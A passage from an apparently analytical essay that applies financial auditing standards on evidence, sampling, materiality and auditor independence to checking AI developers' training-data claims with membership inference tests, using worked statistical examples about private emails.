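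Relevance also depends on timing and detail. A summary describes the data behind particular models, so the auditor has to test one of those models, not a successor trained on newer data. The PCAOB staff guide *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) gives the example of a file of orders from wholesalers. Without contract terms, product codes or locations, the file might be of no use for testing whether a drug company's sales took place. A test that indicates only that a model has learned something about Ana's grandfather also lacks the necessary detail, because it doesn't identify a document or show how the developer got it.

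### Reliable evidence, and more of it

Auditors also have to judge how far they can trust each piece of evidence. The PCAOB gives them four general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can edit a record.
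- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files.

ISA 500 has a similar list and adds that written evidence is better than oral. It also warns that all such rules have exceptions. For instance, a source may be independent of the company but lack knowledge of the subject. The draft revision would have auditors evaluate reliability, which they now need only consider, and lists five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. The AUASB notes that these are not a checklist and that auditors would choose the ones that matter for each procedure.

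Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant and reliable. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of misstatement is higher and less when each piece is better. But under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". Under the slightly softer international wording, it "may not" compensate.

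At first sight, dataset inference breaks this rule, because it adds up weak signals from many texts and gets a strong one. It works when the weakness is random error. It fails when all the texts share a bias. Suppose each email's score has a random error of about 1, and Ana's emails also score 0.1 too high because of their subject matter, whether or not the developer used them. For an average over n emails:

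error ≈ 0.1 ± 1/√n

With 25 emails, the random error is about 0.2, which hides the bias. With 10,000 emails, the random error falls to 0.01, and a bias ten times that size looks like overwhelming proof that the developer used her mailbox. Banaei and colleagues' pooled test gave this kind of false result on arXiv papers that the model had not been trained on. Testing another thousand emails would not help an auditor who doubted the comparison texts.

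According to the IAASA text, auditors ordinarily get more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds, or from different sources, than from the same items considered individually. A modest positive result from a membership test and a contract with a data broker would support each other because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Asking the company

The easiest way to learn what a developer trained on is to ask its staff. Auditors routinely do this, and call it inquiry, but the PCAOB does not accept company personnel's answers alone as sufficient evidence for an assertion. Under ISA 500, inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but it ordinarily can't show that there are none.

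This is a reasonable way to treat answers from people who have a stake in them. An engineer who admits that the team trained on customers' emails is probably telling the truth, because the admission goes against the engineer's own interests. If the engineer denies it, they may be lying, or they may not know because they work on a different part of the data.

Some users ask the chatbot itself what it was trained on. Its answer is even weaker evidence than the engineer's. Auditors question people who know the subject, but a language model normally has no access to a list of its training data. It produces a plausible reply, which may be based only on the developer's public statements.

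### Files that have passed through the company

Much of the evidence in a modern audit comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through the company's computers. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which the PCAOB adopted in June 2024, covers this evidence and applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence*, 2025).

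The new paragraph requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that ought to prevent or detect changes. Auditors may skip separate tests if they conclude, from the risks and what they have already learned, that there is at most a remote possibility that a change made the information unreliable.

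The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) works through three cases:

| What the company hands over | What it did with the information | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| PDF invoices for many small purchases from unrelated suppliers | Stored them as received | No separate test, because the risk is low and a harmful change is unlikely |
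| A daily bank feed of customers' payments | Converted it for its accounting software | Compares some payments with bank statements already found reliable, or tests the controls |
| Tax rates for each country | Typed them into its tax system | Compares them with the tax authorities' websites, which is enough |

A developer's copy of a public dataset is most like the tax rates, because an auditor could compare it with the published version. A collection of messages from a data broker is more like the bank feed, because the developer will have filtered and reformatted it and an auditor would want to see the broker's original.

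Paragraph .10A doesn't exactly fit a model's outputs, because the developer made the model and did not receive it from an outside source. The outputs are closer to what auditors call information produced by the company. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of such information, or the controls over its accuracy and completeness, and to judge whether it is precise enough. But the concern behind paragraph .10A, that a company may change information before the auditor sees it, applies fully to a membership test run through a commercial interface, because the developer's software sits between the tester and the model. For ordinary business reasons, that software may round the probabilities, filter the answers, or send the request to a newer version of the model than the one the summary describes.

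The auditor can download an open-weight model and compute the probabilities on their own computer, which removes the doubts about the interface. But the developer still controlled the data preparation and training.

### A membership result as evidence

Suppose an auditor tests some of Ana's emails on a commercial chatbot. By the criteria above, the result would get mixed marks:

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
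|---|---|---|
| Relevance to occurrence | Fair | A positive result for a whole collection supports the claim that the developer used it, but one for a single email is weak |
| Relevance to completeness | Fair if positive, poor if negative | A positive result may expose an unlisted source, but the test misses most emails that the developer used |
| Independence of the source | Poor | The developer built the model and runs the service |
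| Directness | Good for the answers, poor for membership | The auditor collects the answers but has to infer what the training data contained |
| Original documents | Poor | The auditor sees neither the email in the training data nor a copy of it |
| The company's controls | Unknown | An outsider can't examine how the developer versions or filters the model |
| Simplicity of processing | Poor | The result depends on estimated probabilities, comparison texts and a threshold |

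Directness is the hardest of these to grade. The auditor types the prompts and receives the answers without going through the company's staff, but the answers come from a product that the company built and runs. The international standard also ranks direct evidence above evidence obtained "indirectly or by inference", and membership tests, which researchers call membership inference, rely on inference. An auditor who watches a stock count sees the goods, whereas one who runs a membership test sees the probability of a word such as "tuba" and has to infer from it whether the model was trained on the text.

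The PCAOB points out that observation covers only the moment at which it takes place, and that people may carry out a process differently because someone is watching. Similarly, a developer that recognized an auditor's account or style of query could respond to it differently. We need not assume that any developer does this, but an auditor could not detect it from the answers.

Processing gets a low mark because the PCAOB warns in its 2021 staff guide that complex steps raise the chance of error, and that adjusted data may be less reliable, especially if the method of adjustment is unclear. Niu, Ge and Huang's method for estimating word probabilities on commercial chatbots is complex, but an auditor could at least repeat it because it is public, unlike the rounding or filtering inside a commercial service.

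*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the developer works against the test. In its hypothetical dispute, a prosecutor with black-box access to the model submits a text and claims that the developer trained on it. The accused developer wants to limit its liability and may legally reword or summarize texts before training on them. A judge, who cannot see the training data, decides by comparing the test's score with a fixed threshold.

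Their condition for usable evidence is robustness. If someone replaces a text with a reworded version that has the same meaning, the score should change by less than some fixed margin:

|score of the text − score of the reworded text| < margin

When a test meets this condition, an email and its reworded version get the same verdict if the email's score is at least the margin away from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the margin is 0.05. If an email scores 0.30, its reworded version scores above 0.25, so both get the same verdict. Ana's email scored 0.23 in the worked example, which is within the margin, so a reworded version could score 0.19 and get the opposite verdict even if the test met the condition.

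Existing membership tests don't meet the standard of evidence a financial auditor needs before giving an opinion. Ertan and colleagues found that their membership signals weakened sharply when the model had trained on reworded text, and they concluded that membership tests alone are not enough to settle copyright disputes.

The condition may be stricter than some claims require. If a developer says it never trained on the exact text of users' emails, a test that misses paraphrases is still relevant. But few people would be reassured by that claim, because a paraphrase of Ana's email would still reveal where the spare key is.

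The developer's influence does not damage all results equally, however. A developer that wants a negative result has many ways to get one. It can reword or deduplicate the data, withhold probabilities or filter the output, and several of these are normal practice anyway. A false positive would seldom help it, except where it has padded its list with respectable sources that it never used. Even then, the obvious way to make a model look as if it had trained on a licensed archive is to train it on the archive, which makes the entry true. (It could use only a small part and let readers imagine that it used the whole, but that is a misstatement about amounts.)

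So a positive result that goes against the developer's interest deserves more weight than a negative one that serves it, if the comparison texts are sound. In this respect, a membership test is rather like an auditor's inquiry, which can reveal a misstatement, but a reassuring answer is not enough to show that there is none.

### When evidence conflicts or is missing

An auditor might test posts from a support forum for recovering gamblers and get a strong positive result, even though the developer's summary doesn't mention the forum and the developer's staff say they never scraped it. AS 1105 would then require the auditor to carry out whatever procedures are necessary to resolve the conflict, and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. ISA 500 has an equivalent rule.

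There may be an innocent explanation. The comparison posts may have been on easier or harder subjects, or other websites that the developer did list may have quoted the forum. The auditor could repeat the test with better comparison posts or only with forum posts that nobody quoted, and could ask for the crawler's records. If the developer did use the forum, the auditor also has to recheck the other entries, because the PCAOB does not let auditors assume that an error is isolated.

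The auditor then has to give an opinion or explain why they can't. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* describes three alternatives to a clean, or unqualified, opinion, and the IAASB's *ISA 705 Revised* has the same three:

| Opinion | What the auditor tells readers | How it might apply to a training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for a particular matter | The developer left out the forum, but the rest of the summary has good support |
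| Adverse | The statements as a whole are not fair | The developer left out most of its personal data |
| Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no opinion | The developer refused access to its records |

An auditor who lacks evidence must first try to get more. If that fails, the auditor must either qualify the opinion or disclaim one, depending on how much the missing evidence could matter. A gap that affects one item may justify a qualification, while a gap that could affect many items points to a disclaimer. If the client has imposed a significant restriction on the evidence, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. The auditor may also be able to resign.

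A refusal can be evidence. The IAASA text gives the example of managers who won't provide a written statement the auditor has requested. If a developer declined to confirm in writing that it hadn't trained on private messages, an auditor would note the refusal, but it would be weak evidence of wrongdoing because the company's lawyers might advise silence whatever the facts were.

The judge that Ertan and colleagues describe can only rule that the developer used the text or that the prosecutor failed to show it, so missing evidence helps the developer. Under the auditors' rules, a developer can't get a clean opinion if evidence is missing, which gives it a reason to open its records that an accusation alone doesn't.

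The PCAOB also restricts how auditors word their doubts. A qualified opinion must concern the possible errors in the accounts, not just the auditor's lack of access. A disclaimer of opinion must include the reasons for it but must not identify the procedures the auditor carried out, because they might overshadow the disclaimer. An auditor who reported 10,000 clean membership tests and then declined to give an opinion would break this rule.

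An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the financial statements as a whole also may not approve selected parts of them, which auditors call a piecemeal opinion. Membership tests lend themselves to this kind of report because they might support a finding that the developer used eight of its listed datasets, while giving almost no support for the claim that it used nothing else. An auditor with only black-box access would have to disclaim an opinion on the training data summary as a whole, and could not approve those eight entries separately.

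These rules bind auditors of financial statements, so researchers who check training data can publish test results whether the evidence is strong or weak. Auditing standards for other subjects may also develop. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that staff are gathering information on assurance for subjects beyond accounts and sustainability, and that the board has discussed adding AI and cybersecurity assurance to its catalog of technology matters.

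A developer could also ask an auditor to examine less. The PCAOB allows an auditor to report on a company's balance sheet alone, and doesn't count this as a restriction if the auditor has unlimited access to the information behind the balance sheet and can carry out every procedure they consider necessary. By analogy, an auditor might report only on a developer's list of public datasets, but would need unlimited access to the information behind it, including the developer's own records of what it downloaded and what it fed into training.

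## How many clean results would show that a source was not used?

In early December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that big technology companies had given it "clear commitments" not to train AI models on private communications in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. The commission, which leads enforcement of EU data protection law for some of the world's largest technology companies, did not name the companies that made the commitments. *Irish DPC* (Touil, 2026) reports that several firms had dropped plans to train on the private messages, including emails, that their AI agents read.

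Suppose one of these companies releases a new model, and an auditor checks the promise by running a membership test on some emails. The test flags none of them. How much this supports the promise depends on how the auditor chose the emails, how many there were, and how often the test misses an email that the developer used.

### How auditors sample

Auditors rarely check everything. If a company made 40,000 payments last year and a manager should have approved each one, the auditor looks at some of them and draws a conclusion about the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* sets the rules for this sampling in the United States. Many other countries use ISA 530, and Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025).

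The population is all the items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, here the 40,000 payments. The sampling frame is the list the auditor draws from, such as the payments ledger. Under both standards, every item in the population should have a chance of selection, so a payment missing from the ledger is a problem however carefully the auditor samples the others.

The auditor also sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of unapproved payments they could accept without changing their plans. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and the auditor examines 60 payments and finds that all were approved. If 5% of all payments lacked approval, the chance of drawing 60 approved ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably lower. Two or more unapproved payments among the 60 could lead to the opposite conclusion. The total number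 of payments hardly matters unless it is very small, so a sample of 60 would also be enough for four million payments.

That 4.6% is a sampling risk, the risk that checking a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item the same way would. Auditors worry most about wrongly accepting a claim, because when they wrongly reject one, they normally do more work and discover the mistake.

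Nonsampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, including using a procedure that misses an error in the items examined. An auditor could examine all 40,000 payments and still miss the forged signatures. The PCAOB expects good planning and supervision to make this risk negligible.

With a membership test, the risk that the test fails to flag a used email is far larger than the sampling risk. Suppose the developer used 5% of the emails in the population, and the test flags 5% of used emails and no unused ones. A randomly drawn email then has a 0.25% chance of being both used and flagged, and 60 randomly drawn emails would all come back clean 86% of the time. Testing every email would eliminate the sampling risk, but the test would still miss 95% of the emails that the developer used.

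### Texts that people volunteer

An outside auditor can't draw emails at random from strangers' mailboxes, so the obvious alternative is to ask for volunteers. AS 1105 lets auditors select specific items, such as ones that look suspicious or risky, but the PCAOB warns that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". For example, an auditor who examines the ten largest payments can't use the results to draw conclusions about the other payments.

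People who volunteer their emails for a test probably differ from other users. Many will care about privacy and may have switched off data sharing, which makes the developer less likely to have used their messages. Others will volunteer because they already suspect their emails were used. Nobody knows the net effect, so 5,000 clean results from volunteers support a conclusion only about those 5,000 emails.

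A reliable positive result doesn't have this limitation. A single private message that was used in training disproves the claim "We did not use private messages", no matter how the auditor found the message. Volunteers can therefore help an accuser a good deal, but can do little to help a developer show that its claim is true.

A mail provider could draw users at random and ask their permission, but some would refuse. Under PCAOB rules, auditors testing whether a company follows a procedure ordinarily count any item they can't examine as a failure. By that rule, if the provider drew 299 users and 100 refused, the failure rate would be 33% before anyone ran a test.

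Epidemiologists have a less strict way to handle refusals. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues discuss a survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused an HIV test. Those who refused were on average younger and better educated, so the researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them. This raised the share of positive tests only slightly, from 5.3% to 5.4%. A mail provider could make a similar adjustment because it knows something about the users who refuse, although it may not know the characteristics that matter.

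### From 299 emails to 680,000

Suppose the auditor can draw emails at random from all the private messages that the developer could have used, and wants 95% confidence that the developer used fewer than 1% of them. Veterinarians have the same problem when they certify that a region is free from a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Veterinarians instead assume that the disease is present at some low rate, and calculate how likely they would be to miss it. An accuser has to overcome the presumption that the developer did not use a text, whereas this auditor presumes that the developer used 1% of the emails and needs enough clean results to make that implausible.

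With a perfect test, the chance that n emails all come back clean is

chance of no flags = (1 − usage rate)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − usage rate) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so the auditor needs 299 emails.

If the test catches only some of the used emails but never flags an unused one, the usage rate shrinks to the share of emails that are both used and caught:

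n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − usage rate × true positive rate)

With a true positive rate of 5%, the auditor would need to test ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995), or 5,990, emails. An auditor who stopped at 299 would learn very little. If the auditor initially thought it 50% likely that the developer used 1% of the emails and 50% likely that it used none, 299 clean results would raise the probability that it used none to only 54%.

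Other evidence can reduce the number. The PCAOB describes a model in which the auditor multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × test risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other checks miss it. In one PCAOB example these are 100%, 50% and 30%, and the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%. The test may then miss the error 33% of the time, so about 2,200 clean emails would be enough. But the auditor would need good grounds for the 50% and 30% figures, and an outsider has hardly any.

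False positives are much more expensive. Suppose the test also flags 1% of unused emails. The auditor can no longer wait for a single flag, because flags will turn up even if the developer kept its promise. The share of emails that the test flags is

share flagged = usage rate × true positive rate + (1 − usage rate) × false positive rate

If the developer used no emails, this is 1.00%. If it used 1% of them, it is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.04%. The auditor has to distinguish 1.00% from 1.04%. Calling these shares p₀ and p₁, and accepting a 5% risk of error on each side, the standard formula is

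n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The test would need about 680,000 emails. It would flag around 6,800 of them if the developer had used none and around 7,100 if it had used 1%.

The numbers grow quickly when the auditor wants to rule out a lower usage rate:

| Usage rate to rule out | Perfect test | Catches 5%, no false positives | Catches 5%, flags 1% of unused emails |
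|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 598 | about 8,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,990 | about 680,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,914 | about 67 million |

If the usage rate is ten times lower, the auditor needs ten times as many emails when the test produces no false positives. False positives raise that to about a hundred times as many, because the formula then divides by the square of the difference the auditor is looking for.

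A true positive rate of 5% is also slightly optimistic. Banaei and colleagues measured 3.8% with their ideal reference model, and at that rate, ruling out a usage rate of 1% would take about 1.4 million emails.

Developers that have told the truth about their training data can also fail if the sample is too small. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives figures for tapeworm infection, using a test that catches 94% of infections and wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. The aim is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected. A region with no infections has an 8.7% chance of meeting that standard with a sample of 100 people, and a 93.2% chance with a sample of 7,500.

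Veterinarians often avoid the problem by investigating every positive, and Meletis and colleagues treat false positives as negligible for that reason. If someone could look up each flagged email in the developer's training data, the auditor would again need 5,990 emails, with about 60 false alarms to check.

### Emails from the same mailbox

All of these figures assume that whether the developer used one tested email gives no information about whether it used another, and that the test's errors on different emails are independent.

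The first condition is doubtful because a developer that took one email from a mailbox probably took the rest. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction for animals from the same herd, which is to multiply the sample size by a design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

For emails, b is the number tested from each mailbox, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results from one mailbox are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than expected by chance and 1 if they are identical. If the developer uses either a whole mailbox or none of it and the test is perfect, ρ is 1 and D equals b. Three hundred emails from Ana and two of her friends would then count as only three observations.

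With a weak test, extra emails from one mailbox do help, because each gives the test another chance to catch a used email. If the test catches 5% of used emails and has no false positives, 100 emails from a used mailbox would produce at least one flag 99.4% of the time. The auditor could then rule out a 1% usage rate with about 300 mailboxes, or 30,000 emails. That would mean persuading 300 people to take part instead of 5,990. This works only if the misses are independent. If the developer had reworded everything in the mailbox, the test might miss all 100 emails for the same reason.

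The figure of 680,000 also assumes that the auditor knows the false positive rate exactly. If the rate were really 1.04% instead of 1%, a developer that had used none of the emails would get the result the auditor expects from one that had used 1% of them. An auditor who had to measure the rate on a separate set of unused emails would need about 1.4 million emails in each set. Even then, a slight mismatch in date or subject between the two sets could produce a difference of 0.04 percentage points.

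### Estimating the share that the developer used

Instead of testing for one particular usage rate, the auditor can estimate it. The share of emails flagged is a bad estimate, as Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed for medical tests. Their correction, the same one that estimates how much of a listed dataset a developer used, subtracts the false positive rate from the share flagged and divides the result by the difference between the true and false positive rates. If the test flags 104 of 10,000 emails, and the true and false positive rates are 5% and 1%, the estimate is (1.04 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 1%. Edwards and colleagues also give the uncertainty, which for known error rates is

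standard error = √(share flagged × (1 − share flagged) / n) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The standard error of the estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, because dividing by 0.04 multiplies every error by 25. The data are therefore consistent with any usage rate from zero to about 6%. If the test had flagged 90 emails instead of 104, the estimate would have been −2.5%. An impossible negative rate like this can arise by chance, but it can also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for the texts being tested.

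The result of the HIV survey depended heavily on those rates. Of the 225 participants tested, 12 (5.3%) were positive. After the correction, Edwards and colleagues estimated that 2.4% were infected, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The survey therefore could not establish that the true figure was above zero, even though the test catches 94% of infections. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, which had been measured on only 32 uninfected people.

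Some newer methods estimate the usage rate without a true positive rate. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* ranks each suspect text among unused ones to get a p-value. The p-values of unused texts spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used texts should rarely have values near 1. If values near 1 are 5% rarer than they would be with no used texts, then at least about 5% of the texts were probably in the training data. But a weak test gives used texts high p-values almost as often as unused ones, so the estimate comes out too low. The method can therefore support an accusation, which needs only a minimum usage rate, but it does little to clear a developer because that requires a maximum.

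*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an image collection was used to train an image generator. The researchers use a different kind of generator to rework the suspect images into artificial unused ones, then compare the membership scores of the two groups. On one model, the estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a developer who used a third of an archive from one who used all of it, but not to rule out the use of 1%. The researchers also left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, because other methods already test whether any were used.

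### Where the true positive rate could come from

For a commercial model, the 5% true positive rate in these calculations is a guess. The rate depends on the model and its training as well as on the test. Measuring it requires texts that the developer is known to have used, which an outsider doesn't have.

To estimate the test's true positive rate, the auditor could write 1,000 emails that resemble real ones and have the developer add them to the data before training starts. If the test later flags 50 of them, the true positive rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. A cautious auditor would use the bottom of that range, which raises the number of clean results needed from 5,990 to about 8,100, still assuming no false positives.

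The auditor uses the seeds to measure how often the test misses emails that were in the training data, so the seeds should look like ordinary correspondence. The random canaries that Zhang and colleagues accept as evidence are easier to detect, so an auditor who used them would overestimate how many real emails the test detects.

Adding seed emails to the training data requires the developer's help, so the developer would know which emails were seeds. If it repeated them a few extra times in training, the measured true positive rate would rise, and later clean results would look more convincing than they should. An auditor could instead post the seeds on public websites without telling anyone, but then a clean result on a seed might mean either that the test missed it or that the developer never collected it.

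Texts that the developer admits using are easier to get. The auditor could draw a random sample from a public dataset named in the training-data summary. If the developer used only part of the dataset, the sample will include texts it never used, and the measured detection rate will be too low. That error at least leads the auditor to test more emails than necessary rather than too few. *Provable Training Data Identification* also suggests passages that the model can reproduce word for word. These are a poor choice here because a model reproduces the texts it has memorized best, and a test that catches all of them may still miss nearly every email that occurred once in the training data.

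Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates must be transportable, meaning that rates measured in the validation study must also hold for the people or texts in the main study. Public web pages often exist in many copies and private messages usually don't, so error rates measured on web pages may not hold for private messages. The ideal validation set would be private messages that the developer had trained on, but the developer says there are none. Conversations that users agreed to share with a chatbot's developer may be the nearest substitute, though the developer may have used them at a different stage of training.

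### A population without a list

The reasoning so far assumes that the auditor can sample from all the private messages the developer might have used, but no list of them exists. They could include mail on the developer's own servers, mailboxes sold by a broker, leaked archives, and messages pasted into a public forum. Any list an auditor can get covers only some of these messages, such as those of one mail provider's users, and 299 clean results from that provider would not support any conclusion about another provider's customers.

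Under ISA 530, auditors must obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete. The PCAOB has auditors test the completeness assertion by drawing from a source that would include any omitted items.

Auditors have a well-established way to find debts that a company left out of its accounts, called the search for unrecorded liabilities. Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December and pays a printer $90,000 on 20 January. The auditor finds the invoice and a delivery note showing that the paper arrived on 18 December, then checks whether the year-end accounts include the debt. A McGraw Hill auditing textbook recommends doing this for large payments made during a limited period after year-end. The search works because suppliers expect to be paid, so payments for omitted debts tend to show up later in the company's bank statements.

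*Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a fraud scenario from the US Defense Department's Inspector General, shows what such a search can find. Managers at a government agency told employees to leave some transactions out of its records. Auditors noticed that invoices were missing, and the managers they asked gave no useful answer. The auditors then compared suppliers' invoices, delivery documents and payments, and found that 85 of 120 transactions were unrecorded.

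The counterpart for training data would be an outside record of how the developer got the messages. Whether one exists depends on the source:

| Source of the messages | Possible outside record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A data broker or another company | The seller's contract, invoice and delivery record | A sale doesn't show that the developer trained on the messages |
| A public website | The site's log of visits by crawlers | A crawler may hide its identity, and the site may have deleted its logs |
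| A leaked archive | Usually none | People can pass copies around privately |
| The developer's own mail or chat service | None | The messages never leave the company |

Sellers' records may become more useful. A WIRED report, which the privacy organization EPIC lists as *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, indicates demand for this kind of text, and a company that sells its staff's emails will normally keep the invoice. But training on a free copy creates no debt, so the developer may never make a payment that an auditor could trace. For messages on the developer's own servers, which are the ones most users worry about, an auditor would have to start with the developer's internal records.

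When an outside record exists, the auditor can test far fewer emails. Suppose a broker's ledger shows that the developer bought 50,000 mailboxes. The auditor can then sample from that collection to test whether the developer trained on it. The same weak test would flag 5% of the emails if the developer used all of them, and 1% if it used none. About 190 emails, each from a different mailbox, would be enough to distinguish the two cases with a risk of error below 5% in each direction, if the auditor counts five or more flags as evidence of use. The auditor would again need a larger sample if the developer might have used only a small part of what it bought.

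### When one message is material

For private messages, a tolerable rate of 1% is very lenient. A developer with access to a billion messages could have used nearly ten million of them and still passed. The rate an auditor can tolerate depends on how much error would be material.

Accountants have sometimes treated any error below 5% as immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but says that relying on a percentage alone has no basis in law or in the accounting literature. It says a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it affects the company's compliance with regulatory requirements or conceals an unlawful transaction. These criteria are for financial statements, but they could also apply to a developer that broke its promise to a regulator.

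Legal liability also often depends on the number of people or works affected, not the volume of data. *Provable Training Data Identification* cites a lawsuit in which the film company Strike 3 accuses Meta of infringing copyright in at least 2,396 films. The potential damages exceed $350 million, or nearly $150,000 per film, even though any one film would be a tiny part of a large training set. EU data protection law gives rights to each individual. Ana can complain about the use of her email whether or not the developer used anyone else's, and the harm to her depends on what the email reveals, such as a diagnosis or the hiding place of a key.

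If a single message is material, sampling can't support the claim that the developer used none. An auditor would have to draw 950 million messages out of a billion to have a 95% chance of including the one that was used. The PCAOB has auditors examine items individually when accepting any sampling risk would be unjustified. But a test that catches 5% of used messages would most likely miss that one even if the auditor tested all one billion.

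The developer could respond to a confirmed positive by saying the email was included by accident, perhaps because someone had posted it on a public forum. ISA 530 allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly that doesn't represent the rest of the population. The FRC's text restricts this to "extremely rare circumstances" and requires further work that gives the auditor a high degree of certainty. More clean results from a test that misses most of the emails that were used could not provide that certainty.

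## Who may run the test, and what would make them independent?

Whoever runs a membership test decides which emails to test, what to compare them with, which score to use and where to set the threshold. A tester who wants a particular answer can make it more likely through these choices, without falsifying anything. Financial auditors have similar freedom when they choose samples and judge a company's estimates, so the law restricts their ties to the companies they audit.

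### The rules for auditors

In the United States, the main restrictions on who may audit a company are in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Auditors fail its general test if they can't judge the client impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they can't, so an honest auditor can fail because of how a relationship looks. The SEC first considers whether the auditor and the client have a mutual or conflicting interest, and whether the auditor would be checking their own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, or serving as its advocate.

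Under the detailed rules, members of the audit team may not own any shares in the client, and if the client is a bank, they may not keep more in an account there than deposit insurance covers. The fee can't depend on what the auditor finds. The lead partner must leave the audit after five consecutive years and may not return for the next five. A team member must generally wait about a year before taking a senior financial post at a listed client.

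The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management and recruitment, investment banking, legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit. Several of these would leave auditors checking their own work. The Act also made the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Under Rule 2-01, the committee must approve the auditor's work in advance, case by case or through a detailed policy.

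Many other countries base their rules on the Code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). It names five threats to an accountant's objectivity: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. An accountant who finds a serious threat must remove its cause, apply a safeguard such as a review by an outsider, or give up the work. To limit dependence on one client, the Code normally requires an audit firm to resign if a listed company provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for five years in a row.

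A firm that specialized in testing AI models would struggle to stay within the 15% limit because there are so few large developers. It would need at least seven clients of equal size.

### The people who run membership tests

No law applies these rules to membership tests. If one did, most of today's testers would have something to explain:

| Tester | Main threat | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
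| Ana, or a publisher that owns the texts | Self-interest | A positive result could win damages |
| An expert hired for her lawsuit | Advocacy | Her lawyers can drop an expert who finds nothing |
| An academic with free credits or special access | Self-interest, intimidation | The developer can withdraw the access |
| A firm hired by the developer | Self-interest, familiarity | The firm wants next year's contract |
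| The developer's own staff | Self-review | They would be testing data that their colleagues prepared |
| A regulator | Intimidation | A government can cut its budget or replace its leaders |

Rule 2-01 mostly concerns auditors who are too close to the client. Ana's expert has the opposite problem, which the phrase "conflicting interest" would cover. An expert whose fee depended on winning would also break the ban on contingent fees, if that ban applied.

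Even a flat fee can influence an expert. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They told some that the prosecution was paying and others that the defense was. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The differences were larger on the instrument that required more judgment. Choosing comparison emails also requires a lot of judgment, so Ana's expert could favor her in good faith.

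Whether academics are independent depends partly on how they get access. The SEC doesn't count an auditor's dealings with a client as a business relationship if the auditor is merely "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". A researcher who pays for a normal subscription fits that description. One who relies on free credits or a private research interface would have more trouble claiming independence, because the developer might end the arrangement over an unwelcome paper.

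Some researchers work for developers. Jamie Hayes was at Google DeepMind when he and colleagues published the study with 128 reference models. Its finding that strong tests perform poorly is convenient for developers, but few people outside these companies could have afforded the experiment. Wang and colleagues' tests on Pythia also did poorly, and others can repeat them more easily. Academics have the opposite bias, because a new test that works is easier to publish than one that fails. Tests seemed to do well on WikiMIA, for example, until other researchers examined the benchmark.

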